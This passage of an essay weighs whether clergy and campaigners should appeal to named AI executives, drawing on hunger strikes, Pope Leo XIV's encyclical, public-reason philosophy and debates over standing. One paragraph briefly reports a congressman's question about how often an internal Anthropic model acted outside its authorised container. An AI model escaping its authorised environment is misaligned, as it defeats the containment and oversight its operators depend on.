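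Stop The AI Race (2026), the group that now organises Trazzi's campaign, treated this as an answer to the hunger strike and concluded that "public pressure works", which is more than the evidence supports. Hassabis was speaking to an interviewer four months later and described a hope he had held for years. He also said what he would advocate, whereas Trazzi had asked what DeepMind would do. Still, the strikers had raised the question publicly, and his reply was close to the one they wanted.

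The group then took the request to Amodei, Altman and Musk. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reports that dozens of people marched from Anthropic's office to OpenAI's and xAI's on 21 March 2026. They asked each chief executive to commit to stopping if every other laboratory credibly did so, with independent auditors to check. The writer Robin Sloan joined a second march in July. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) writes that a march against AI in general would not have been worth joining, but that this demand was impressively precise.

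Amodei came close to accepting it on 6 December 2026. The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) quotes him as saying that if there were a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", "we should do it". He thought such a pause, especially a lasting one, was very unlikely but worth trying for. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) adds that he opposed a pause by the American industry alone and thought a global slowdown more realistic. There is no sign that the marchers prompted him, and he did not promise that Anthropic would halt. But people can quote his words back to him if such a pause is ever on offer.

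Two days later, reporters asked China's foreign ministry about his remarks. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, neither accepted nor rejected a pause, but called for a global governance framework "based on broad consensus" and for measures to keep AI from getting out of control. His remarks had still led to a reply from a government that protesters in San Francisco had no way of reaching.

A leader who meant to race could still promise to stop if the other companies did, counting on one of them to refuse. One online critic of Trazzi's fast argued that the companies would never all agree unless the US government made them, so Trazzi should have asked Hassabis to urge the government to stop everyone. Hassabis moved some way in that direction in July 2026, when he proposed a standards body. According to Semafor, the body would see new models 30 days before launch, and the laboratories could coordinate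 a slowdown if it found major risks.

### What makes a named appeal a good one

A good named appeal asks for something specific that the person can do. Reichstadter's request for an explanation easily meets this standard, but ending the global race was beyond Amodei's power. Trazzi's request mostly meets it, since Hassabis could have made the statement, though Alphabet could have overruled him when it came to acting on it. A person's power can also change. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive in August 2026 to become chairman. Campaigners who want a promise to hold after the person who made it changes roles should probably address the company as well.

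A hunger strike that began outside Anthropic in late November 2026 shows how easily a clear request can get lost. Elliot Callender said he would end his fast if any one of eight conditions were met. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that they include a ratified treaty against further AI development, a collapse of civil infrastructure lasting more than 72 hours, and a credible new theory of how agents make decisions. Anthropic can do nothing about most of these.

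Callender was on his tenth day without food on 2 December, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026). One of his conditions is much better than the others. He wants every Anthropic product to carry a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" that explains the danger. The company could do this alone, and it has already given its investors a similar warning in its prospectus. Amodei would struggle to explain why the company should warn shareholders but not customers.

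An appeal also needs evidence that the person addressed would find hard to dismiss. Some of the best is a promise that the person or their company has already made. In August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK published a letter to Google whose signers included Des Browne, a former British defence secretary. They complained that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March without details of its safety testing, and asked the company to clarify its commitment. A spokesperson told *Time* that Google had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute, but *Time* established that it had not done so before release. Because Google had already made a commitment, the signers could ask whether it had kept its word without having to persuade it that AI was dangerous.

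The person addressed should also have a fair chance to answer, and others should be able to tell whether the answer is complete. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to Amodei on 10 August 2026 with questions about security incidents involving Anthropic's models. Amodei replied two weeks later. Casar (2026) wrote back, complaining that Anthropic had not released the logs he had asked for or fully answered most of his questions. One of the unanswered questions was how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. A congressman gets replies more easily than most people do, but anyone can number their questions and publish the ones that go unanswered.

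The statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" doesn't meet this last condition. Its signers asked the public to reject what the company was doing. They may have been right to warn the public, but they made no request that Amodei could accept or refuse.

Anthropic's current delay in training its next model would be a good subject for an appeal to a leader by name. Someone could write to Amodei and ask him to say publicly, before training starts, which test results would make him extend the delay beyond January. They could send him the letter a week before making it public and offer to print his reply beside it. He could answer in a paragraph, and in January everyone could compare the actual results with what he wrote.

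## The case for teaching principles without naming persons

If a bishop sent Amodei such a letter, OpenAI might be the first to benefit. Newspapers would report that the church was worried about one company's training plans, and readers might infer that it was less worried about the others'. This is the objection from partisanship, which means taking, or seeming to take, the side of one party or rival under cover of a moral claim. People who raise it think religious leaders and scholars should teach what anyone with power over frontier AI owes to everyone else, and let the power holders and the citizens who watch them work out who is falling short.

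### How the encyclical addresses its readers

*Magnifica Humanitas* is the best-known recent attempt to teach principles without naming persons. In nearly 43,000 words, Leo XIV names none of the people who run AI companies. He rules out "humiliating or antagonistic words" in paragraph 14 and appeals to developers as a class in paragraph 111. The Next Web's *Pope Leo's first encyclical reads as tech regulation as much as theology* notes that he speaks directly to governments, parliaments and the executives of the largest AI companies, which is unusual for a papal text. But he identifies them only by their positions, and he calls for "a political system that does not abdicate its responsibility" without saying which systems have done so.

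Leo returns several times to Nehemiah, who organised the rebuilding of Jerusalem's walls, and the example helps to explain his choice not to name persons. First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?* quotes his comment that the work depended on "the shared responsibility of all". A letter to a dozen executives would leave out the engineers, investors, teachers and parents whom Leo also wants to take part.

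General teaching also lasts longer. Leo XIII didn't single out any factory owner when he wrote about industrial labour in 1891, and Catholics still argue from his encyclical 135 years later. If Leo XIV had addressed Hassabis as chief executive of Google DeepMind in May 2026, the reference would have been out of date by August.

Paragraph 14 concerns tone and does not forbid names. A speaker can name someone courteously, as King did when he wrote about Earl Stallings. The main reasons for leaving names out come from older Catholic documents.

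### What the council and Paul VI taught

Section 76 of the Second Vatican Council's *Gaudium et Spes* (1965) states that the Catholic Church is not "bound to any political system", and that church and state are each independent in their own field. It adds that the church would give up even rights it legitimately holds if using them would "cast doubt on the sincerity of her witness". By this reasoning, a bishop entitled to criticise a chief executive might still hold back if listeners would suspect him of helping a competitor.

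The same section preserves the church's freedom to "pass moral judgment" on public matters when fundamental rights or the salvation of souls require it. A serious chance of killing people surely concerns their fundamental rights. Section 76 therefore lets a pope condemn reckless AI development, and it does not forbid him to name those responsible.

The bishops also distinguished what Christians do as citizens, on their own responsibility, from what they do with their pastors in the church's name. A Catholic engineer who writes to Altman speaks only for herself, but a pope who does so seems to speak for about 1.4 billion people, many of whom disagree with the pope about AI.

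Paul VI (1971) added a different reason in *Octogesima Adveniens*. He wrote in paragraph 4 that countries' situations varied so widely that he could hardly offer one solution for all of them, and that doing so was neither his ambition nor his mission. He asked Christian communities to study conditions in their own country and decide, with their bishops and other people of goodwill, what changes to seek. He also warned against using the Gospel to promote "particular temporal options", or political programmes.

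Paul VI left the application of the principles to people closer to the facts, and they may well need to use names. If the pope teaches that nobody may gamble with strangers' lives, Catholics in San Francisco may be the right people to say which company is doing it. Paul VI's reason, that circumstances differ greatly between countries, is also weaker for AI than for his own subjects, such as housing and trade unions, because the same frontier model is available in Lagos and Lyon.

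The council showed that a text can be quite specific without naming anyone. In section 81 the bishops called the arms race "an utterly treacherous trap for humanity" and asked for disarmament "at an equal pace according to agreement", with workable safeguards. Readers in 1965 knew which two governments had most of the weapons. Either government could have accepted the request without admitting that the other was right. A similar request would make sense for frontier AI today.

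### What can go wrong when a speaker names someone

*The MisAnthropic Statement* shows how naming one company can help its rivals. Whatever its signers intended, a reader who gave up Claude because of it would probably have switched to a competitor whose safety record the statement did not examine. A successful moral appeal can have a worse effect, because conscientious leaders are the most likely to respond to it. If a bishop asks one company to hold back and it agrees, he may have moved business to companies whose leaders would have ignored him.

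An appeal that names nobody can also reach audiences that an appeal that named someone would not. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Pope John XXIII begged governments over the radio to negotiate, without naming Kennedy or Khrushchev. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, printed his plea on its front page the next day, which it would hardly have done with a plea to Khrushchev alone. The Statement on Superintelligence likewise blames no one, and both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed it. They probably would not both have signed a letter blaming Trump or Biden.

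Many listeners judge a moral claim by which side it seems to help. A Republican who agrees that AI developers must protect the public may stop listening once the speaker criticises a Republican president.

Outsiders may also get the facts wrong. OpenAI's own engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand it until July, so a critic who blamed a particular manager in June would have been guessing. A false accusation can damage someone long after the speaker withdraws it. The principle that companies must investigate strange behaviour before continuing would have been sound whoever was at fault.

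Finally, people named in public may face threats. Altman's San Francisco home was attacked on 10 April 2026, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that a Texas man faces charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, and that officers found a manifesto that advocated killing AI chief executives and investors. He has pleaded not guilty. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

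Five days after the attack, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee. He showed a guard an envelope with a top executive's name on it, said the executive was "going to be killed", and said he needed to warn someone. Nobody was hurt, and police made no arrest. Ellis and colleagues add that San Francisco police have responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

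None of these reports links the incidents to a sermon or an open letter, and Altman was famous long before anyone appealed to him. The danger is a better reason not to name less prominent people, such as a safety manager without a bodyguard, who usually couldn't grant the request anyway. It is also a reason not to call a chief executive humanity's murderer, since an unstable listener might conclude that violence was self-defence. A polite request for test results carries much less risk.

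### When accusation ends the discussion

In *Prophecy without Contempt* (2016), Cathleen Kaveny, who teaches law and theology at Boston College, contrasts two ways of arguing about morality in public. In deliberation, people weigh reasons and consequences to decide what to do. In prophetic indictment, a speaker accuses others of violating a fundamental obligation, as the Hebrew prophets accused Israel of breaking its covenant with God. Kaveny points out that these accusations resemble lawsuits, and a lawsuit needs a law that binds both sides. Puritan preachers in New England could denounce their congregations fiercely because both believed in the same covenant.

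Without that agreement, an accusation starts a fight about the law itself. Once a speaker calls a policy a grave evil, anyone who wants to weigh its benefits and harms looks like an accomplice, so the discussion tends to stop. Kaveny compares indictment to chemotherapy, which can save a very sick patient but also poisons healthy tissue. A society may need indictment when ordinary moral discussion has gone badly wrong, as it had over slavery. She also wants accusers to be humble, and admires Lincoln's second inaugural address, in which he suggested that the Civil War was a punishment for both North and South.

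By this standard, critics have fairly good grounds for accusing Altman or Amodei of recklessness, because both men have signed a statement that AI could cause extinction. They have weaker grounds for accusing Trump, who denies the danger, because the argument would then be about whether the danger exists. But a president who calls the warnings a hoax is trying to end the discussion himself, and that may be the sort of breakdown for which Kaveny would allow harsher rhetoric.

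Kaveny's warning is about accusing people, though, and a speaker can name someone without accusing them. Someone who writes to Amodei to ask which test results would make him extend his delay names him and invites him to deliberate. A preacher who condemns greedy men who gamble with children's lives names nobody but still accuses people. Kaveny's book therefore gives good reasons to accuse people sparingly but only weak reasons to avoid naming them.

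### Left and right read the encyclical

Leo named no politicians or executives in his criticism, so the reception of *Magnifica Humanitas* is a rough test of whether leaving out names prevents a partisan reading. *Pope Leo XIV Takes on the Silicon Valley Oligarchy*, an article in the left-leaning American magazine The New Republic, treats it as an attack on technology billionaires and the Trump administration. Leo criticised transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits, and the writer names Elon Musk as its most famous adherent. The writer also comments that Leo "does not even need to say the president's name" when he deplores politicians who spread misinformation and ridicule their opponents.

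The reviewer for First Things, a conservative religious journal, also found left-wing politics in the text, but disliked them. The reviewer, a self-described conservatively inclined Catholic in Silicon Valley, complained that the encyclical was full of "concerns familiar to the progressive left", such as low wages for the people who label training data. The New Republic had picked out the same passage for praise.

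Yet the reviewer also praised Leo's account of how AI differs from human intelligence, and found the Catholic social teaching he summarised "chastening". Other conservative Catholics judged the encyclical mainly as theology. *A Magnanimous Note of Gratitude to Pope Leo XIV*, published on the traditionalist site OnePeterFive, thanked him for returning to the principles of Thomas Aquinas, while New Daily Compass's *Magnifica Humanitas the thousand interpretations and a language barrier* complained that key terms were unclear. Leaving out names didn't stop readers from reading the text as partisan, but it may have kept some conservatives reading. They would probably have found it harder to thank Leo for a document that criticised Trump by name.

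### The answer on the plane

On 28 September 2026, a journalist on Leo's flight home from France asked him what the United States and China in particular should do to keep AI from posing catastrophic risks to humanity. Trump had told the UN General Assembly the week before that fears of AI were a "hoax", and had called them a "SICK conspiracy" online.

Leo said he was not panicking and slept at night, but thought people should take the experts' concerns seriously. ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I don't think that that is 'fake news' as some have said". He rejected the idea that the experts were after "financial" or some other benefit. He wanted political leaders, AI leaders and social organisations to meet and discuss what was happening. The Tablet's *Aboard Papal Plane From France, Pope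 Leo XIV Speaks on AI* (2026) notes that he did not directly mention the United States or China.

Leo was less careful about Jensen Huang. Nvidia had launched safety software for AI agents that day, and Leo said he had just read that "the head of Nvidia" claimed to have found a way to put guardrails into AI. He added that this was the same man who wanted "no limits placed and no government regulation". That description identified Huang as clearly as his name would have. But Leo was criticizing Huang to reporters and did not ask him to do anything, so this was not a named appeal.

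It may also have been inaccurate. Huang had told CBS News that month that he agreed with Trump on AI safety and thought the fears went too far (Constantin, 2026, *'I don't think that that is fake news'*). He had also suggested that the panic was a way for the cybersecurity industry to find new business (Lotz, 2026, *Pope rejects AI "fake news" claims after Trump calls fears a "hoax"*). Huang was dismissive, but neither remark amounts to opposing every limit on AI, and his company had just released some.

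Many reporters took Pope Leo's remarks as an attack on Trump. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried began its headline with "Contradicting Trump" and listed the two men's earlier quarrels over the war in Iran and immigration. Euronews' *Pope Leo XIV calls for additional international AI safety guardrails* (2026) also described Leo as contradicting the president. Catholic outlets were more restrained. Dulle, in the Jesuit magazine *America*, led with Leo's remark about panic. McLellan (2026), in *Pope Leo says alarm over AI is not 'fake news'*, stressed in the headline that Leo remained optimistic.

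A White House official told Lotz that the hoax Trump had in mind was Democrats using worries about AI to score points weeks before the midterm elections. This was narrower than Trump's own claim that month that the feared events "won't happen". So Leo had drawn a small clarification from the White House without mentioning the president. The official also turned a question about catastrophe into one about the elections, as advocates of restraint would have predicted.

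Leo's decision not to name Trump didn't do much good here because "fake news" is so closely associated with the president. A pointed allusion like this has most of the disadvantages of naming someone and few of the advantages. The audience knows who is meant, but the person criticised hasn't been asked for anything and so doesn't have to answer.

The answer also favoured one side of the industry. By vouching for the experts' motives, Leo defended people like Evan Hubinger, who works for Anthropic, against the charge of drumming up business. In the same answer, he criticised the head of Nvidia. Anthropic was then preparing to sell its shares. There is no sign that Leo wanted to help the company, but an investor could have taken his words as an endorsement of its sincerity.

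### What supporters of naming reply

Supporters of named appeals first reply that general teaching lets each leader assume it is about someone else. According to The Next Web, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft responded to the encyclical with formal expressions of respect. None had to say whether it was one of the companies Leo was worried about. Although commentators readily supplied names, a leader is much less likely to name himself.

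They also say that silence can favour a side. Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah spoke at the event in May where Leo presented the encyclical. The Next Web thought this placed the text on one side of the debate over AI policy, because Anthropic had spent two years arguing for outside oversight. The First Things reviewer concluded nearly the opposite, that Silicon Valley would be delighted to have the pope's embrace and an encyclical that passed over hard truths. Both were reacting to a company's presence on the stage. Careful wording could not have offset that, but Leo could have invited several companies or none.

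Pius XII's Christmas broadcast of 1942 is the most painful example of papal silence. He spoke of hundreds of thousands of innocent people condemned to death, sometimes only because of their nationality or race, but named neither the Nazis nor the Jews. Critics have argued ever since that this spared the murderers. His defenders point to the Netherlands, where the Catholic bishops had publicly protested against the deportation of Jews that July. A week later the Germans arrested Catholics of Jewish descent, among them the philosopher Edith Stein, whom they murdered at Auschwitz. This defence depends on a specific danger to other people. Critics of AI companies in democracies can rarely point to a comparable danger, so they need another reason for not naming anyone. A Chinese bishop considering a letter to Xi Jinping might have reason to fear such a danger to others.

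The third reply is that speakers can name people even-handedly. Someone could send the same question to the heads of all the leading companies on the same day and publish every answer together. Trump and Xi had met in Washington the week before Leo's flight, and ABC News reports that they agreed to explore a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that affect national security. On the plane, Leo could have asked both presidents, by name, to have it working by a certain date. Trump could hardly have called this request a Democratic plot, because he had already agreed to explore the idea.

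Identical requests can still affect companies unequally. An equal pause, for example, leaves the leader in front. A request to answer a question or publish a test result is fairer because it burdens every company roughly equally. When one company has behaved worse than the others, blaming them all equally is unfair to the rest, so a critic with good evidence should name that company alone, even though this will please its rivals.

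### Officials and candidates

The charge of partisanship is strongest near an election, but admonishing an official means asking them to use the powers of their office in a certain way, which is different from telling voters who should hold that office. US tax law bars churches and other charities from campaigning for or against candidates, although the Internal Revenue Service told a court in July 2025 that it does not interpret the ban as covering what a church says to its own congregation in worship.

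A speaker can check whether a letter is partisan by asking whether they would send it, with only the name changed, to a successor from the other party. A request that Trump let independent inspectors test frontier models before release would pass, but a letter saying that his party cannot be trusted with AI would not. Trump was not on the ballot in November 2026, but his party's candidates were, so even the request for inspections might have helped Democrats if it had arrived in October. A bishop could reduce that effect by also sending it to the leaders of both parties in Congress or, if no decision was due before the vote, by waiting until after the election.

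## Who has the right to admonish them

Even if a bishop writes to both parties and waits until after the election, the president might reply that religion has no place in national security, that a church with its own scandals shouldn't lecture anybody, or that a man who has never trained a model can't know what he is asking for. These replies challenge the bishop's right to make his request, but none of them shows that the request is a bad one.

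### Babel in the Senate

Public reason is the idea that political demands should rest on grounds that citizens of different faiths and outlooks can accept. John Rawls, the American philosopher who did most to develop it, argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that because laws force everyone to obey, people owe one another reasons that do not depend on sharing a religion. In "The Idea of Public Reason Revisited" (1997), he relaxed this rule with what he called the proviso, which allows people to bring religious arguments into political debate at any time, provided that in due course they also give political reasons sufficient to support the same policy.

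A sentence from *Magnifica Humanitas* makes a good test. Leo XIV writes that the main choice is not for or against technology but "between constructing Babel or rebuilding Jerusalem", and he contrasts a power that "claims to dominate the heavens" with people who work together "in the presence of God" (quoted in full in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical*, 2026). Suppose an American senator reads the sentence aloud in support of a bill that would let outside inspectors into AI laboratories.

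Rawls would allow this if the senator also gave a reason that a non-believer could accept. She would fail that test if she could only say that God scattered the builders of Babel, but the encyclical also contains a secular reason. Leo writes that AI tends to increase the power of those who already have money, expertise and data, and that small groups can use it to "influence democratic processes" to their own advantage.

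Nicholas Wolterstorff, an American Protestant philosopher, rejected the test in *Religion in the Public Square* (1997). He doubted that all reasonable citizens would accept any one set of reasons. Many believers also think God requires them to base their politics on their faith, so a rule against doing so asks more of them than of other people. On his view, the senator could quote Leo without giving any other reason, as long as she argued civilly, kept to the law and aimed at justice rather than her own advantage.

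The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas took a middle position in "Religion in the Public Sphere" (2006). He agreed that it was unfair to make ordinary believers translate everything they say into secular terms, so Leo could talk about Babel in Rome and a Catholic could repeat it at a town meeting. But he wanted a filter between public debate and the institutions that make binding decisions, and would even have let a parliament's presiding officer strike religious justifications from the record. The senator would have to make the argument about concentrated power without mentioning Babel. Habermas also thought unbelievers should help with the translation and be open to learning from the religious version. A secular reader might notice that the people of Babel all spoke one language, and wonder what happens when one company's model answers everybody's questions.

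Leo passes all these tests, because Rawls applied his rule to what officials, candidates and voters do with church teaching, not to the teaching itself. Public reason is also a rule about using state power, and a bishop who asks Amodei to delay a model isn't using any. The objection would be stronger if the bishop threatened to refuse communion to a Catholic senator over an AI bill, because her vote also binds Hindus and atheists.

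It would also be stronger against a law justified only by religion. Häggström points out that Leo, unlike secular sceptics about machine intelligence, can appeal to the belief that God gives people immortal souls. A law that denied AI systems any protection on that ground alone would fail Rawls's test. But Leo's demand for oversight doesn't depend on a belief in souls, and some people outside his church welcomed the encyclical. Fauria (2026) quotes a meme account with more than 3 million followers: "Love my woke pope (I'm not even Catholic)."

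### Casting the first stone

Standing is the right to admonish or blame someone, and a speaker may lack it even when the criticism is true. The classic modern discussion is "Casting the First Stone" (2006), which the political philosopher G. A. Cohen wrote after hearing an Israeli ambassador condemn Palestinian terrorism on British radio. Cohen asked whether the ambassador was in a position to condemn the terrorism, not whether it was wrong. He described two ways to challenge a critic without defending the act. One can accuse the critic of doing something similar ("look who's talking") or of having helped to bring the act about ("you're involved in it yourself").

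Philosophers now usually call these defects hypocrisy and complicity. They often add meddling, which Linda Radzik examined in "On Minding Your Own Business" (2011). If a man breaks a promise to his wife, she can demand an explanation, but a stranger at the next table in a restaurant probably can't.

R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that hypocrites offend against equality, because they expose other people to blame while protecting themselves from it. That explains why we resent them, but not why their criticism would be less true. Ori Herstein argues in "Understanding Standing" (2017) that a demand gives its target a new reason to respond, and that a defect of standing lets the target set aside this reason but not the reasons that already existed. Suppose Musk demanded that Altman delay a model while xAI was training one like it. Altman could fairly decline to explain himself to Musk. But if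 the model was dangerous, he should still delay it, and he would owe an explanation to a retired nurse who made the same demand.

In "The Standing to Blame: A Critique" (2013), Macalester Bell argues that a hypocrite's blame can still be appropriate, since it may teach the wrongdoer something or stand up for the victims. Even if she is wrong, a critic who lacks standing can easily get around the problem by asking someone else to make the criticism.

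### Churches, rivals, staff and users

The weakest charge against critics of frontier AI is that they are meddling. If a company's work might kill everyone, it is everyone's business, including a pope's. The charge makes more sense when critics object to an executive's marriage or religion.

Hypocrisy is a bigger problem for the Catholic Church. Leo wants independent oversight of AI companies, but for decades many bishops dealt with sexual abuse by priests in secret, without any such oversight. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the church as diminished by those scandals and sees AI as a chance for it to reassert its moral authority. An executive could fairly reply that the church has done no better. The church's best response is to admit the failure, because it would then be holding itself to the standard it applies to others. Leo did something similar in the encyclical when he apologised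 for the Holy See's part in legitimising slavery, which *Pope Leo called AI an 'instrument of domination, exclusion and death.'* (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026) describes as the first such apology by any pope. The article also reports that Vatican officials declined to say who had contributed to the encyclical, which is awkward for a church that asks companies to be transparent.

The church is also slightly complicit. Anthropic lists three Catholic thinkers, including Bishop Paul Tighe of the Vatican's culture and education office, as contributors to the document that guides Claude's behaviour (McLellan, 2026, *Pope Leo, Anthropic co-founder call for church-tech ethics partnership*). Helping to make a model more honest is very different from helping to start the AI race, but Tighe would find it harder than an outsider to condemn the model.

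Rival executives have the least standing, because they usually do what they criticise and gain if the target obeys. In October 2026, *OpenAI's Altman* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Altman had called ascribing religion to AI models a "safety issue". If he meant Anthropic's models, Anthropic might suspect a competitor's motive, but it would still need to find out whether he was right. A rival can improve its standing by offering to accept the same limit. A chief executive who offers to stop if the others do is not a hypocrite for continuing until they answer.

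Cohen's second reply can be used against employees of AI companies. Jacob Coxon had helped to train the kind of model he later warned about, though he had at least stopped. Staff who stay can say "we" instead of "you", as Evan Hubinger did when he wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence. That is closer to a confession than an accusation, so his involvement does not undermine it, and it also makes him a better witness.

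A Claude subscriber who wants Anthropic to stop helps fund what she opposes. But her subscription makes almost no difference to Anthropic, and her employer may expect her to use the product. If using AI disqualified critics, the only people who could object would be those who had never tried it, who would know the least about it.

### Did Claude help to write the encyclical?

Häggström accepts the oddest charge of this kind, that AI wrote large parts of the encyclical. In *Claude, Author of the Humanitas*, Linch ran parts of the text through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a passage. It flagged 11% of the first twenty paragraphs, mostly in paragraphs 7 and 8. It rated the opening paragraphs of four earlier encyclicals as fully human.

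Linch also counted 127 long dashes in the encyclical and nine uses of "genuinely", a word Claude is known to overuse. *Dilexit Nos*, an encyclical of similar length that Pope Francis published in 2024, uses neither. Linch thinks a few officials relied heavily on AI but most contributors, probably including Leo, did not.

To test whether the translators, rather than the drafters, had used AI, Linch had three AI models translate part of an older encyclical from Italian into English. Pangram rated all three translations human. It also flagged more of the new encyclical in Italian than in English. Pangram's makers may have trained it on the older encyclicals as samples of human writing, which would make it likely to rate them human. Pangram also rated the speech Leo gave at the launch human, and that speech could not have been in its training data. But a speech is a different kind of writing,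 so this only partly answers the objection.

The estimates also vary a lot with the sample. Belshaw quotes a report in The Verge that Pangram judged 46% of about 2,000 words to be AI-written and that someone else got 62% for the first chapter. These figures can't establish how much of the whole text AI wrote.

Christopher Hale, a Catholic writer who follows the papacy, called the claim completely false and said the first drafts were written with a pen. That would not rule out AI in later drafts. National Catholic Register's *Inside the Launch of 'Magnifica Humanitas'* quotes an official saying there was "no original" version, and explains that such documents usually combine contributions from people of many nationalities. With so many contributors, it would not be surprising if a few had used a chatbot. The Vatican had not commented as of late May 2026, according to Ground News' *Social Media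 Reacts To Pope Leo's AI Encyclical With 'Dune' Memes* (2026).

On this evidence, some use of AI seems likely, but its extent is unknown, and the identification of Claude rests mostly on style. If the claim is true, the charge of hypocrisy has some merit, because in February 2026 Leo told the priests of Rome to resist the temptation to prepare their homilies with AI. He was talking about preaching, though, and may not have known how officials drafted parts of the encyclical. Another complaint is that the Vatican did not disclose any use of AI. Häggström often consults AI in his own writing, but he still finds something "icky" about letting it influence documents that may shape humanity's strategy for advanced AI, because the model's values might conflict with ours.

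### How much a critic needs to know

At the launch, Leo said of the church, "We do not possess technical answers," and added that it did not want to displace the experts. Mission Societies' *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI* reports that he said the encyclical came out of extensive listening to scientists, engineers, educators, political leaders and families.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer gave a reason to think this might be enough. In *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987), he argued that the best critics are connected to the people they criticise and appeal to values those people already profess. He compared two Hebrew prophets. Jonah arrived in Nineveh as a stranger and announced that the city would fall in forty days. Amos told the Israelites that they were breaking their own covenant by cheating the poor. The priest at Bethel challenged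 Amos's standing, telling him to prophesy at home instead because Bethel was the king's sanctuary. Walzer preferred Amos's approach, although Jonah's listeners repented.

A connected critic of Anthropic needs to know what the company has promised and what it has done. Anyone can read that its purpose is to benefit humanity in the long term and ask how dropping its commitment to pause served that purpose. Appealing to professed values even has some use against the Trump administration, whose order on AI dominance lists human flourishing among its aims. It works less well on a leader who professes only to want to win. If a leader's professed values are the problem, a critic has to appeal to other values.

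Technical ignorance does matter when the critic makes technical claims. In paragraph 99, Leo asserts that AI systems do not understand what they produce. Christopher Olah, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies what happens inside its models, said at the same launch that his team kept finding "evidence of introspection" and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He said he did not know what this meant. Häggström took the remarks as a polite hint that paragraph 99 was wrong. Even if it is, Leo's demand for independent oversight is still sound, because it does not depend on what machines understand. Bishops who want to be heard on oversight would therefore do better to discuss machine minds in a separate letter.

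### Olah at the launch

On 25 May 2026, Leo became the first pope to present an encyclical in person, sharing the panel with Olah, a 33-year-old atheist and billionaire. Some critics called Olah's invitation a papal stamp of approval for Anthropic, which was then suing the Trump administration. Paolo Carozza, a law professor at Notre Dame, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the partnership made him nervous. He had "no doubt" that AI companies "would love to co-opt religious communities" to make their work look ethical. Carozza chairs Meta's Oversight Board, which could raise questions about his own standing, but it doesn't make his worry about Anthropic less reasonable.

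In a speech that Anthropic published as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), Olah said that every frontier laboratory, including Anthropic, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He listed the need to make money and stay at the front of research, geopolitical pressure, and "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition". He thought these would always influence the people inside the labs, however sincere they were. He therefore asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing".

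After this request, Anthropic could hardly object that a bishop has no standing to admonish it, whether because AI is not his business or because he has no degree in computer science. Olah even called it a mistake to think that computer scientists were the best people to handle questions about AI.

The Vatican said it wanted dialogue. An official told McLellan that it did not usually invite outsiders, and that the invitation showed it wished to take a fuller part in current discussions. Andrea Ciucci, chancellor of the Pontifical Academy for Life, argued that those who create the technology must bear responsibility for it, "so we need to talk to them". Brendan McGuire, a parish priest in Silicon Valley, thought it would be "morally reprehensible" to refuse, because the industry's leaders were frightened by what they were making and had asked for help. Winfield and colleagues report that Brian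 Boyd of the Future of Life Institute compared the invitation to a papal audience with a head of state, which nobody takes as an endorsement.

Boyd's comparison is fair up to a point. Popes do receive heads of state they disagree with, but they don't usually ask one to help present a document about how states should behave. Ciucci's reason supports talking to developers but doesn't require putting one on the stage. Walzer thought a critic should stay close to the people he criticises and keep his distance from those who have power over them. By that standard, the document's text is a better sign of the church's independence than who was on the stage. The text attacks the concentration of power in private companies at length, though The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that its account of how AI "grows" uses the same language as Anthropic. The harder test would come if Anthropic did something reckless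 and Tighe or Leo had to decide whether to say so.

### What the companies wanted from faith leaders

Olah also told the Vatican audience that some questions AI raises about human flourishing were "not questions a lab can answer". That year several AI companies put such questions to religious people. Anthropic said in May that it had met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not want to align Claude with any single tradition. The company was looking for "careful, accumulated thinking on how good character actually forms". Altman had described a simpler aim in 2025, saying ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view".

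Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame, went to one of Anthropic's meetings with Christians from several denominations. Staff explained their models in lay terms, then the visitors responded. The questions ranged from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should use a chatbot to learn to read. She found the company more serious about religion than others she had talked to.

Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objects that such projects treat a religion as a rule book from which a company can extract moral principles, when believers live in ways that are "messy, practical, ad hoc". This picture comes from religions based on scripture, mostly Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Training a model on extracted principles could therefore favour those traditions and distort others whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics. Tomoko Masuzawa,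 who studies the history of the idea of world religions, adds that the people who practised what we call Hinduism and Buddhism did not regard them as clearly bounded traditions before European scholars arrived.

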